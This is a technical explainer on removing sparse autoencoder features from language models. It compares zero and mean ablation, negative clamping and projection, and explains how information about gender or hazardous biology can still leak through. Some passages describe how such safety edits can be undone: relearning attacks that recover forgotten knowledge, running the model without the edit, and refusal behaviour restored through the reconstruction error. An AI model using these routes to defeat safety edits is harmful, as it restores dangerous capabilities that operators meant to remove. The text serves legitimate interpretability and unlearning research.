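# Removing sparse autoencoder features: how the choice of intervention and layer affects what leaks through

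## What removing a feature means and what can be left behind

Feature removal changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. The model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers, called an activation, and updates that vector over many layers before predicting the next token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as natural selection or language typical of biographies of women. Someone who wants to remove a gender bias or dangerous knowledge about viruses from a model can look for the related features and switch them off.

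Switching off features often leaves some of the unwanted concept in the model. A classifier can still find it in the activations, the model's answers can still depend on it, or a little further training can bring it back. How much remains depends on the method used to switch the features off and the layer or layers where it is applied.

### From the residual stream to features

Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that pass information through a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that work on one token at a time. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore its starting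 vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

This design makes it hard to remove information completely. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. Attention layers also copy information from one token's stream to another's, so a pronoun at the start of a biography can leave traces in the streams of many later words. An edit at one layer can remove only what is in the stream at that point, and later layers can recompute the attribute from whatever related information remains.

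The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but models seem to represent far more concepts than that. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models do this by representing concepts as directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If so, no single coordinate of the stream represents just one concept, and an SAE is an attempt to recover the separate concept directions.

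An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how strongly each feature is present. For feature $i$ it takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with an encoder direction $w_i$, adds a constant $c_i$, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each of these feature activations by a decoder direction $v_i$ and adds up the products. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the whole decomposition as

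$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

where $b$ is a constant bias vector and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reproduce. Training pushes $\varepsilon(x)$ down and at the same time penalises feature activations, so that only a few features fire on any one token. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token. One of them fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

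Each feature in the equation has an encoder direction $w_i$, which detects the feature, and a decoder direction $v_i$, which is what the feature contributes. These two vectors can differ, so anyone who wants to delete "the direction" of a feature has to choose between them. The size of the reconstruction error also matters for removal, because the error has no labels and no one can pick a concept out of it by choosing a feature. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary.

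### What an intervention changes

Templeton and colleagues set out the usual procedure. While the model runs, they stop at the chosen layer and split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They set the activation of one feature to a value of their choice, leave the error as it was, add the two parts together again and let the later layers run on the result. They do this at every token. If $S$ is the set of features to remove and $f_i'$ the new value for each, everything outside $S$ cancels and the edited activation is

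$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in S} \bigl(f_i' - f_i(x)\bigr)\,v_i$$

The methods differ mainly in the value they use for $f_i'$: zero, an average over some dataset, or a fixed negative number. Projection instead deletes everything along a direction, regardless of how strongly the feature fires.

Adding the error back keeps the edit small, because setting a feature to zero then changes the activation only at tokens where that feature fires. Without the error term, the later layers would receive an imperfect copy of the activation at every token, and nobody could separate the damage done by the removal from the damage done by the SAE. However, any part of the attribute in $\varepsilon(x)$ still reaches the later layers, and the error term does carry information that the model uses.

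Removing a feature leaves the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, unchanged. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, say that with their method the original knowledge is still in the weights and only the output changes. Anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the edit. So this kind of removal can protect a model only if its operator keeps the weights private and gives people access through an interface, or if its users don't want to undo the edit.

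### Three levels of leakage

Leakage is whatever of the removed attribute or knowledge someone can still read, show or recover after the intervention.

At level 1, a probe can still detect the attribute. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, for example, whether a biography describes a man or a woman. Blind orchestra auditions have a similar problem. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) notes that a curtain hides the player, but the sound of their shoes can still reveal their gender, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. A fixed probe, trained before the removal, may fail only because the edited activations are unlike those it was trained on. A probe retrained on the edited activations is a harder test of the removal.

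At level 2, the information that was meant to be removed still affects the model's behavior. Similarly, someone who can no longer recite their door code may still be able to type it. For example, a chat model still correctly answers a question it should no longer be able to answer, or a classifier still makes different decisions for men and women.

Level 3 is recovery, where the behaviour disappears but returns after some further training or a small change to the activations. A person who spoke a language as a child and lost it may relearn it within weeks of moving back, much faster than a beginner could. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) describes relearning attacks, in which an adversary trains the treated model a little more, sometimes on text only loosely related to the forgotten material. If the knowledge comes back quickly, the removal probably suppressed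 it rather than erased it.

Passing level 1 does not guarantee passing level 2, because a probe can be weaker than the model it examines. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 or −1, equally often, for biographies of women, and always 0 for biographies of men. Both groups then average 0. *LEACE* (2023), which derives a formula for erasing a concept from activations, proves that when the group averages coincide, no linear probe can reach a lower expected loss than a constant guess (for any convex loss, which covers the usual way of training probes). Yet two ReLU units can compute the coordinate's absolute value, which identifies the gender every time. Transformers have nonlinear layers throughout, so a later layer could do this computation. We can conclude that the model cannot use a concept because no probe can read it only if the family of probes is expressive enough relative to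 the model, and linear probes usually are not. A probe also reads only one place, such as the last token at one layer, while the model can draw on every earlier token.

The format of the test can also hide information that remains in the model. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, object to probes that only pick an answer from a multiple-choice list. Such a probe fails if anything disrupts the ranking of a few candidate tokens at one position, even if the activations still hold the full answer. They instead train a new output layer on the activations at each depth and use it to generate the answer.

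Passing level 2 does not guarantee passing level 3 either. The last step of a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix $W$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. So if $Wv$ has the same entry for every token for some direction $v$, moving the activation along $v$ has no effect on the output, however much information lies along $v$. Reisizadeh and colleagues make this precise. Let $S$ be the secret, let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$, and let $\delta$ measure how far $Wv$ is from constant. Under their assumptions about noise, the output carries at most $\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ of information about $S$, while the amount in the activation does not depend on $W$. Unlearning can therefore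 reduce the information in the output to zero without removing any from the activation. The model then answers as if it had forgotten the secret, but a small change to $W$ could be enough to undo the effect.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes another route to the same situation in a toy network. A useful score can stay just below a ReLU's threshold, so that the output is zero for every input. Restoring one bias value partly exposes the score again, but this requires a saved copy of the earlier network, which an outsider may not have. The toy network is also far simpler than a language model. Still, the example shows why an output that is always zero is weak evidence of deletion.

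Conversely, a probe may read an attribute that plays no part in what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that one has to intervene on the features to find out whether the model uses the attribute. Leakage at level 1 is therefore not always a failure, but it is one if the operator shares the activations with others, who can train their own classifiers. If users see only answers, the concern is leakage at level 2, and also at level 3 once they can fine-tune the model.

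### Two typical jobs

One common task is to remove gender from a profession classifier. The data come from De-Arteaga and colleagues, who collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the text after the opening sentence. Marks and colleagues made a deliberately bad classifier by training it on Pythia-70M's activations for only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted the label perfectly, just as profession did. They traced its accuracy to 67 SAE features, inspected each by hand, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They scored its decisions against profession, where accuracy should be high, and against gender, where accuracy should fall to chance, or 50%. This is a level 2 test. It measures whether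 the decisions follow gender, but a separate probe might still read gender from the same activations.

The other job is to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a chat model. It needs a forget set, which holds what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds what it should keep. In Muhamed and colleagues' strict definition, the two sets together make up the training data, and the ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. Nobody retrains a large model to check this, so in practice the sets are samples. For biology, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used research papers from the PubMed database as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. Farrell and colleagues use sets of this kind to choose which features to remove. They rule out any feature that fires often on the retain text, then select those that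 fire most often on the forget text.

The usual test for this is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It measures dangerous knowledge only by proxy, because Li and colleagues did not want to publish dangerous facts. Their experts instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is a component of it. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that a model could help one. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, so to exclude lucky guesses, Farrell and colleagues count only the questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. This leaves 172 questions for gemma-2b-it, one of the two models they test.

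The usual comparison is RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, which changes the weights by fine-tuning. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as pushing the activations on forget text towards a fixed random vector while holding those on retain text near their original values. With $h$ for the activations of the model in training, $h_0$ for those of the original, $u$ for a random unit vector, and $c$ and $\alpha$ for two constants that the user sets, training minimises

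$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2$$

SAE edits are appealing because they come with a list of features that a person can inspect. By contrast, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU's training takes a lot of compute and that nobody can tell from the new weights what it changed.

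In both jobs, reducing leakage tends to cause more side effects, meaning worse performance on things that were meant to stay. A feature for hospital wards helps the model recognise nurses, but it also carries information about gender in data where most nurses are women. Much of the biology behind a dangerous virus also underlies vaccines. Because decoder directions are not quite at right angles, even a well-chosen edit slightly disturbs neighbouring features, and the disturbance grows with the number of features edited and the size of the change. Farrell and colleagues check for side effects with questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and with the model's prediction error on ordinary web text. These checks are indispensable because a model wrecked by an edit and a model with a perfect removal would both guess on WMDP-Bio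 and score about 25%, and only their scores on the retained material would differ.

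## The four interventions written out and applied to one example

All four interventions move an activation along a feature's decoder direction, but by different amounts. Let $h$ be the activation of one token at the chosen layer, $f$ the feature's value on that token, and $d$ its unit-length decoder direction. Mean ablation also uses the feature's average $m$ over a reference dataset, and negative clamping uses a positive number $c$ that sets how far below zero the feature goes.

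| Intervention | Edited activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $h - f\,d$ |
| Mean ablation | $h - (f - m)\,d$ |
| Negative clamping | $h - (f + c)\,d$ where $f > 0$, and $h$ elsewhere |
| Projection | $h - (d \cdot h)\,d$ |

The first three interventions use the general formula from the previous section, with the feature's new value set to 0, $m$ and $-c$ respectively. Projection instead subtracts the activation's entire component along $d$, whose size is the dot product $d \cdot h$. That component includes anything other features and the reconstruction error contribute along $d$.

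Every edit is a multiple of $d$, so all four interventions leave the part of the activation orthogonal to $d$ unchanged. Information about the concept in that part remains.

### An example with two features

The numbers below are an illustration, chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the activation has only two coordinates, a horizontal and a vertical one, and the SAE has two features and no decoder bias. The target feature, which someone wants to remove, has decoder direction $(1, 0)$. The other feature should stay, and its direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. One token comes from a text in which the concept is present, the other from a text in which it is absent:

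$$h_{\text{present}} = 4\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, -0.2) = (7.5,\ 3.8)$$

$$h_{\text{absent}} = 0\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) + (0, -0.2) = (3,\ 3.8)$$

The last vector in each sum is the reconstruction error. The two activations differ by 4.5, all of it in the horizontal coordinate. The target feature accounts for 4 of this difference, and the error accounts for the other 0.5 because this SAE captures the concept imperfectly. The kept feature fires equally on both tokens and adds 3 to each horizontal coordinate.

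The two decoder directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Overlap also occurs in real dictionaries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that nearest-neighbour decoder directions in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were substantially closer than random directions would be.

With $m = 1$ and $c = 10$, the edits give:

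| Edit | Concept present | Concept absent | Gap | Accuracy of a retrained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7.5, 3.8) | (3, 3.8) | 4.5 | 98.8% |
| Zero ablation | (3.5, 3.8) | (3, 3.8) | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| Mean ablation, every token | (4.5, 3.8) | (4, 3.8) | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| Mean ablation, only where the feature fires | (4.5, 3.8) | (3, 3.8) | 1.5 | 77.3% |
| Negative clamping | (−6.5, 3.8) | (3, 3.8) | 9.5 | over 99.99% |
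| Projection | (0, 3.8) | (0, 3.8) | 0 | 50% |

The last column depends on the added assumption that the error also contains random horizontal noise with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the concept and too small to affect the feature values. Without this noise, a probe could separate any two points that differ. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of token, the best linear probe is right with probability $\Phi(\text{gap}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

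### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation has no strength to tune, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses it to compare matching features from two SAEs trained on the same layer of a vision model. In the example, zero ablation removes the feature's 4 units and leaves the 0.5 in the error.

A fixed probe would miss this remainder. Its threshold lies halfway between 7.5 and 3, at 5.25, so it would classify both 3.5 and 3 as "absent". Retraining the probe moves the threshold to 3.25 and recovers the remaining signal.

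Mean ablation at every token gives the same result as zero ablation plus a constant vector:

$$h_{\text{mean}} = h_{\text{zero}} + m\,d$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ maps this to $w \cdot h_{\text{zero}} + (b + m\,w \cdot d)$. The extra term is the same for every token, so a retrained probe absorbs it into its constant and reaches exactly the same accuracy. Mean ablation at every token therefore reduces leakage to probes (level 1) no more than zero ablation does. The model's behaviour can still differ between the two because its later layers, like a fixed probe, are not readjusted to the shifted activations.

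The usual reason to prefer a mean is that zero may be an unnatural value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point about whole model components, for which there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. It also lists resample ablation, which copies the value from a contrasting input, and optimal ablation, which picks the constant that harms the model's predictions least. Resampling is better suited to testing whether a component matters than to removal. In the example, it would give the present token the value 0 and the absent token the value 4, so the two would largely trade places.

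Setting an SAE feature to zero is less of a concern, because the feature is already zero on most tokens. Its mean over all tokens is therefore usually small, so zero ablation and mean ablation are similar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on the internal units of language models rather than on SAE features. In five models whose average activations were almost zero, the losses in grammatical accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages were often clearly different from zero.

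The effect of mean ablation depends on which tokens the mean includes. If the target feature fired at 4 on a quarter of the reference tokens, averaging over all of them would give $m = 1$, but averaging only over the tokens where it fires would give $m = 4$. Mean ablation with $m = 4$ would leave the present token unchanged and move the absent token to 7, so every token would look as if it contained the concept.

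Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacement values on a single scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the property of interest and record a component's value on each. A replacement value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{v - \text{midpoint of the two values}}{\text{half their difference}}$$

The dose is +1 at the prompt's own value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the other prompt's value. In the example, the two values are 4 and 0. For the token with the concept, mean ablation is a dose of −0.5, zero ablation −1 and the clamp −6. Zero ablation therefore gives the token the full signal for "absent" rather than a neutral value between the two cases. Zero would be neutral only if the midpoint were zero, which can happen with a neuron that takes negative values but not with a feature that is positive in one case and zero in the other.

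The scale also helps us judge how well a small edit predicts a large one. Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons and other weight-based directions in four language models on true-or-false questions. Between −1 and +1, the contributions of most later components that the edit could reach changed almost in proportion to the dose, but below −1 they levelled off. A strong negative clamp is a dose below −1, so its effect on an SAE feature is hard to extrapolate from a zero ablation.

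### Negative clamping

Farrell and colleagues set a feature to a fixed negative value wherever it fires and leave it at zero elsewhere. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses the same edit to score how well an SAE supports unlearning. The SAE never produces a negative feature value, so this edit adds a steering vector that points away from the concept rather than removing the feature's contribution.

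In the example, the clamp moves the present token by 14 units, from 7.5 to −6.5, and leaves the absent token unchanged. A later layer that responds to a large positive horizontal coordinate receives a strongly negative one instead, which may well change the model's answer. Farrell and colleagues used negative values because zero ablation had not changed the answers.

After the edit, the two tokens are 9.5 apart, more than twice as far as before. The fixed probe, with its threshold at 5.25, classifies both as "absent", so the edit would appear to have worked. But a retrained probe is almost never wrong, because the clamp has moved every token on which the feature fired away from the rest. The clamp can therefore reduce leakage in behaviour (level 2) while increasing it at level 1.

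The size of the clamp determines whether the concept becomes harder or easier to read. In the example, clamping the feature at $-c$ leaves a gap of $|0.5 - c|$. A clamp at −0.5 would close the gap completely by cancelling the part of the concept that is in the error. Beyond $c = 5$, the concept is easier to read than before the edit. In a real model, no single value would cancel the error's part, because that part varies from token to token.

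Clamping also changes the measurement of the kept feature. Suppose a later component measures that feature by taking the dot product of the activation with $(0.6, 0.8)$. The result is 4.84 on the absent token. On the present token it is 7.54 before any edit, 5.14 after zero ablation and −0.86 after the clamp. An edit along one feature's direction changes the measurement of a neighbouring feature by the overlap between the two directions times the distance moved. Here the overlap is 0.6 and the clamp subtracts 14 units, so the measurement falls by 8.4.

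### Projection

Projection sends both tokens to $(0, 3.8)$. No probe can separate two identical points, however expressive it is, and no later layer can either.

However, projection also deletes the kept feature's horizontal part. That feature contributed $5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ and now contributes $(0, 4)$. The component that measures it along its own direction now gets $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ from it instead of 5. This 36% loss equals the overlap squared. It happens on every token, including those without the concept, where zero ablation would have changed nothing.

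The clean result also depends on the assumption that the error differs between the two cases only horizontally. If the error on the present token were $(0.5, 0.3)$ instead of $(0.5, -0.2)$, the activation would be $(7.5, 4.3)$, and projection would leave $(0, 4.3)$ for the present token and $(0, 3.8)$ for the absent one. A probe on the vertical coordinate would separate them. The other three edits would leave the same vertical difference, because they also move activations only horizontally.

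To cover more of the concept, one can project out several directions at once. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$. The edited activation is

$$h' = h - D\,(D^{\top} D)^{\dagger} D^{\top} h$$

where $\top$ denotes the transpose and $\dagger$ the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when no direction is a combination of the others and still works when one is. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, use a matrix of this form with encoder directions as columns.

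The middle factor corrects for overlap when removing more than one feature. In the example, the present token extends 7.5 along the first feature's direction and 7.54 along the second's. Subtracting both components separately gives about $(-4.52, -2.23)$, because this twice removes the part that the directions share. Projecting out the first direction and then the second gives about $(-1.82, 1.37)$, where the second projection has reintroduced a horizontal component. The matrix formula gives $(0, 0)$, as it should, since the two directions span the plane.

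Projecting out $k$ independent directions deletes $k$ dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so projecting out 50 features would delete about 2% of them, though those dimensions may carry far more than 2% of the useful information. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found between 10 and 100 near-duplicate features, whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97 (identical directions would score 1). Projecting out both features in such a pair deletes their common direction and also the direction of the small difference between them, which may have little to do with the concept.

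### Checking whether the feature still fires

A simple way to check an edit is to run the edited activation through the SAE's encoder again. Even after zero ablation, the feature's recomputed activation is often nonzero.

Let $e$ be the feature's encoder direction and $b$ its encoder constant. If the feature is active and the encoder uses a ReLU, then $f = e \cdot h + b$. Now subtract $f\,d$ and encode again. Before the ReLU, the feature's score is

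$$e \cdot (h - f\,d) + b = f - f\,(e \cdot d) = f\,(1 - e \cdot d)$$

The feature stops firing only if $e \cdot d$ is at least 1. Otherwise, it still fires at $1 - e \cdot d$ times its old value.

One encoder that fits the example has $e = (0.9, -0.675)$ and $b = -0.185$. It is at right angles to the kept feature's direction, so that feature doesn't affect its output. It gives 4 on the present token. On the absent token it gives −0.05, which the ReLU turns into 0. Zero ablation changes the present token to $(3.5, 3.8)$. Because $e \cdot d = 0.9$, the encoder then gives $4 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.4$.

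Zero ablation deletes only what the feature writes. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) stresses that zeroing a feature therefore tests claims about its effects, not claims about which inputs activate it. The encoder still picks up contributions from other features, the reconstruction error and the constants. In the example, the kept feature contributes nothing, the error contributes 0.585 and the constant contributes −0.185, which add up to the remaining 0.4 units. Here the error does contain some of the concept. In a real model, the remainder could equally come from an unrelated feature whose direction overlaps with $e$, so a feature that still fires is a reason to look closer but not proof of leakage.

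*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why encoder and decoder directions differ. If all features were at right angles, the best direction for detecting a feature would be its decoder direction. When features overlap, the encoder direction has to tilt away from neighbouring features so that it doesn't respond to them. In the paper's SAEs, which were trained on vectors that represent whole texts, the mean cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was 0.57. The check uses $e \cdot d$, which depends on the length of $e$ as well as the cosine.

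Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, directly measured an $e \cdot d$ of about 0.28 for a feature in Gemma 2 2B that earlier work had linked to names the model does not know. Zero ablation would therefore leave about 72% of the encoder's score, so a score of 15.8, the 95th percentile in their test questions, would drop only to about 11.3.

Dividing the size of the step by $e \cdot d$ makes the encoder output a chosen value, which is how Che and Li set this feature. To make the output zero, the edit is $h - \frac{f}{e \cdot d}\,d$. In the example, this shrinks the gap from 0.5 to about 0.06. For the Gemma feature, however, the step is about 3.5 times as long as in zero ablation, which is equivalent to multiplying the feature's value by −2.5. The encoder then outputs zero, but the edit causes the same spillover as negative steering.

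Matching the requested values more closely in the encoder does not guarantee a more faithful edit either. Che and Li tested two ways of writing values into 147 features of Pythia-70M that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject–verb agreement. One used the ordinary decoder formula. The other searched for a change to the activation that made the encoder return the requested values almost exactly. When Che and Li replaced the values from a sentence with a singular subject with those from its plural counterpart, the decoder formula eliminated 95% of the difference in verb preference and the search eliminated 98%. When they gave the plural sentence the singular values, the decoder formula reproduced 95% of the difference but the search reproduced only 80%. The two methods change the residual stream differently, and later layers read that stream rather than the encoder's output.

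The check can also pass when it should not. After the negative clamp, the present token in the example encodes to −8.6, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the feature looks inactive when the concept is easiest to read. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU encoders for Gemma, and these can also hide a remainder. They output zero unless the score exceeds a learned threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 the leftover 0.4 would not appear. It is therefore better to record the score before the threshold than the feature value after it.

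Laptev and colleagues report a related number, the activation change, $1 - f_{\text{new}}/f_{\text{old}}$, which equals 1 when a feature stops firing. They use it to see whether removing one feature also turns off a related feature later in the same layer. If the edited feature still fires after zero ablation, its own activation change is $e \cdot d$, which is 0.9 in the example.

### Implementation choices that change the result

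Two zero ablations of the same features can be different edits. They differ most in how they treat the reconstruction error. The formulas above keep it, which Cui and colleagues describe as standard practice.

The alternative is to pass on only the edited reconstruction. In the example, both tokens become $(3, 4)$ after zero ablation, and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0. Dropping the error removes the leak but alters every token. Here the vertical coordinate moves only from 3.8 to 4, but in real SAEs dropping the error can change the activation much more than removing the features does. The SAE that Tiwari and colleagues used on Gemma 2 9B reconstructs activations with a mean cosine similarity of 0.89. At that similarity, the error must be at least 46% as long as the activation. Ablating the features shared by their probe and the model's output removed only 5.7% of the activation's length.

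Dropping the error also causes a problem when SAEs are used at several layers, because each later SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have altered, and these can drift from the ones it was trained on (*ReSAE*, 2026).

Benchmark scores may come from the version that drops the reconstruction error. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automate the gender-removal test on biographies and add a version for any set of text classes. In both, they apply a linear classifier directly to the SAE's output, set selected features to zero and measure how the classifier's accuracy changes. This suits their aim of comparing SAEs, but it is too favourable as evidence of removal from a running model, because the classifier's input leaves out the error and the classifier is not retrained after the edit. The error can matter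 a great deal when it is kept. When Cui and colleagues restored suppressed refusal-related behaviour, the recovery depended mainly on the reconstruction error.

A second choice is which tokens to edit. This doesn't affect zero ablation, since subtracting a feature with value 0 changes nothing, but it tripled the gap for mean ablation in the example. If the edit applies only where the feature fires, those tokens get the value $m$ while the others keep 0, so the two groups still differ by $m$. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines mean ablation with a fixed reference value at each position, whether or not the feature fires there, and leaves only the first token of a text unedited.

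Clamping the target feature to −10 on every token would put the present token at −6.5 and the absent one at −7, again a gap of 0.5. Any constant value applied to every token leaves the same gap as zero ablation, so the extra readability of a clamp comes entirely from applying it selectively. Clamping every token also shifts every harmless sentence by 10 units.

Selective editing also requires a threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Farrell and colleagues set it at 0. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* found that values of exactly 0 were rare in its setting and raised the threshold slightly to avoid clamping on tokens where the feature barely registers. A higher threshold spares more harmless text but leaves weak traces of the concept unedited.

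The last choice is between a fixed value and a multiple of the feature's own activation. Laptev and colleagues write the multiple as

$$h' = h + (r - 1)\,f\,d$$

so that $r = 1$ changes nothing, $r = 0$ is zero ablation and a negative $r$ reverses the feature. In the example, $r = -2.5$ has the same effect on the present token as the clamp at −10, because $-2.5 \times 4 = -10$. On other tokens the two edits differ. Where the feature fires at only 0.2, the clamp moves the activation by 10.2 units and the multiple by 0.7. Where it fires at 8, the clamp moves it by 18 and the multiple by 28. A fixed value also erases how strongly the feature fired, since all edited tokens end up with the same value, whereas a multiple preserves that information with its sign reversed.

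The formulas don't make it obvious whether a fixed value or a multiple does more damage. A fixed value changes weak, perhaps accidental, firings most relative to their size, while a multiple has no upper limit on how much it changes strong ones. Farrell and colleagues tried both and got similar unlearning from each, but the fixed value had fewer side effects, especially when they edited several features at once. They also tried setting a feature to a multiple of its maximum over a dataset, as Templeton and colleagues do. That value is still fixed for each feature, but it accounts for features firing on different scales.

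## When zero and mean ablation suffice and when they leave the knowledge in place

Plain ablation works best against a shortcut in a simple classifier. Marks and colleagues showed this with their profession classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. In their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person picks out the irrelevant features.

### Removing gender from a classifier by hand

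SHIFT starts by finding the features that the classifier uses. Ablating every feature in turn would be slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. Let $m$ be the classifier's loss and $a$ the value of a feature. Setting the feature to zero changes $m$ by roughly

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0 - a)$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every feature. The estimate is too low in the earliest layers, so the gradient is taken at ten points between $a$ and 0 instead of one.

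This search produced the 67 features mentioned earlier. For each, a person read the passages of general text on which it fires most strongly and checked which tokens become more or less likely without it. Nobody needed biographies in which gender and profession come apart, except to test the result:

| Classifier, tested on balanced data | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
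|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features set to zero | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels, set to zero | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels, set to their mean | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups are male and female professors and nurses. Before the edit, the classifier got fewer than a quarter of one group right. Zero ablation brought its agreement with gender close to the 50% expected by chance, and selecting features by hand worked as well as selecting them with gender labels. Ablating neurons worked much worse, but that comparison changes both the units and the type of ablation, so it doesn't show that zero ablation is better than mean ablation.

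The extra training used the original biased biographies, in which gender predicts the label perfectly. The classifier could have gone back to using gender if it were still easy to read, but its predictions matched gender even less often. This is only weak evidence that the gender information was gone, because profession predicted the labels equally well.

In the same paper, mean ablation worked on a different task, choosing between singular and plural verbs. Marks and colleagues replaced features with their average values at each position in the sentence. Ablating a few features eliminated Pythia-70M's performance, even with every reconstruction error left in place, while it took ablating hundreds of neurons to get the same effect. The test sentences followed templates, so each position had a meaningful average.

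### Automated versions of the test

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for SAEs called spurious correlation removal (SCR). They replace the human search with a formula. For a feature with decoder direction $d$ and a linear probe with weights $P$, the attribution score is

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar a_{\text{pos}} - \bar a_{\text{neg}})$$

where $\bar a_{\text{pos}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{neg}}$ are the feature's average values on texts with and without the concept. A feature scores high if it both moves the probe and fires more on one kind of text. Karvonen and colleagues ablate the features with the highest scores. They either have a language model discard features related to profession, as a person does in SHIFT, or compute the scores with a probe trained to predict gender, which needs no judge.

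The result is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on profession, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the ablated classifier matches the oracle's accuracy. Before the extra training, SHIFT's score is $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or 0.86.

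SCR needs data with two correlated labels. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any set of text classes. Karvonen and colleagues train one probe per class, ablate the features selected for class $i$ and measure how far the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ changes. With $\Delta_{ij}$ for this change, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \max_{i}\,\Delta_{ii} - \max_{i \neq j}\,\Delta_{ij}$$

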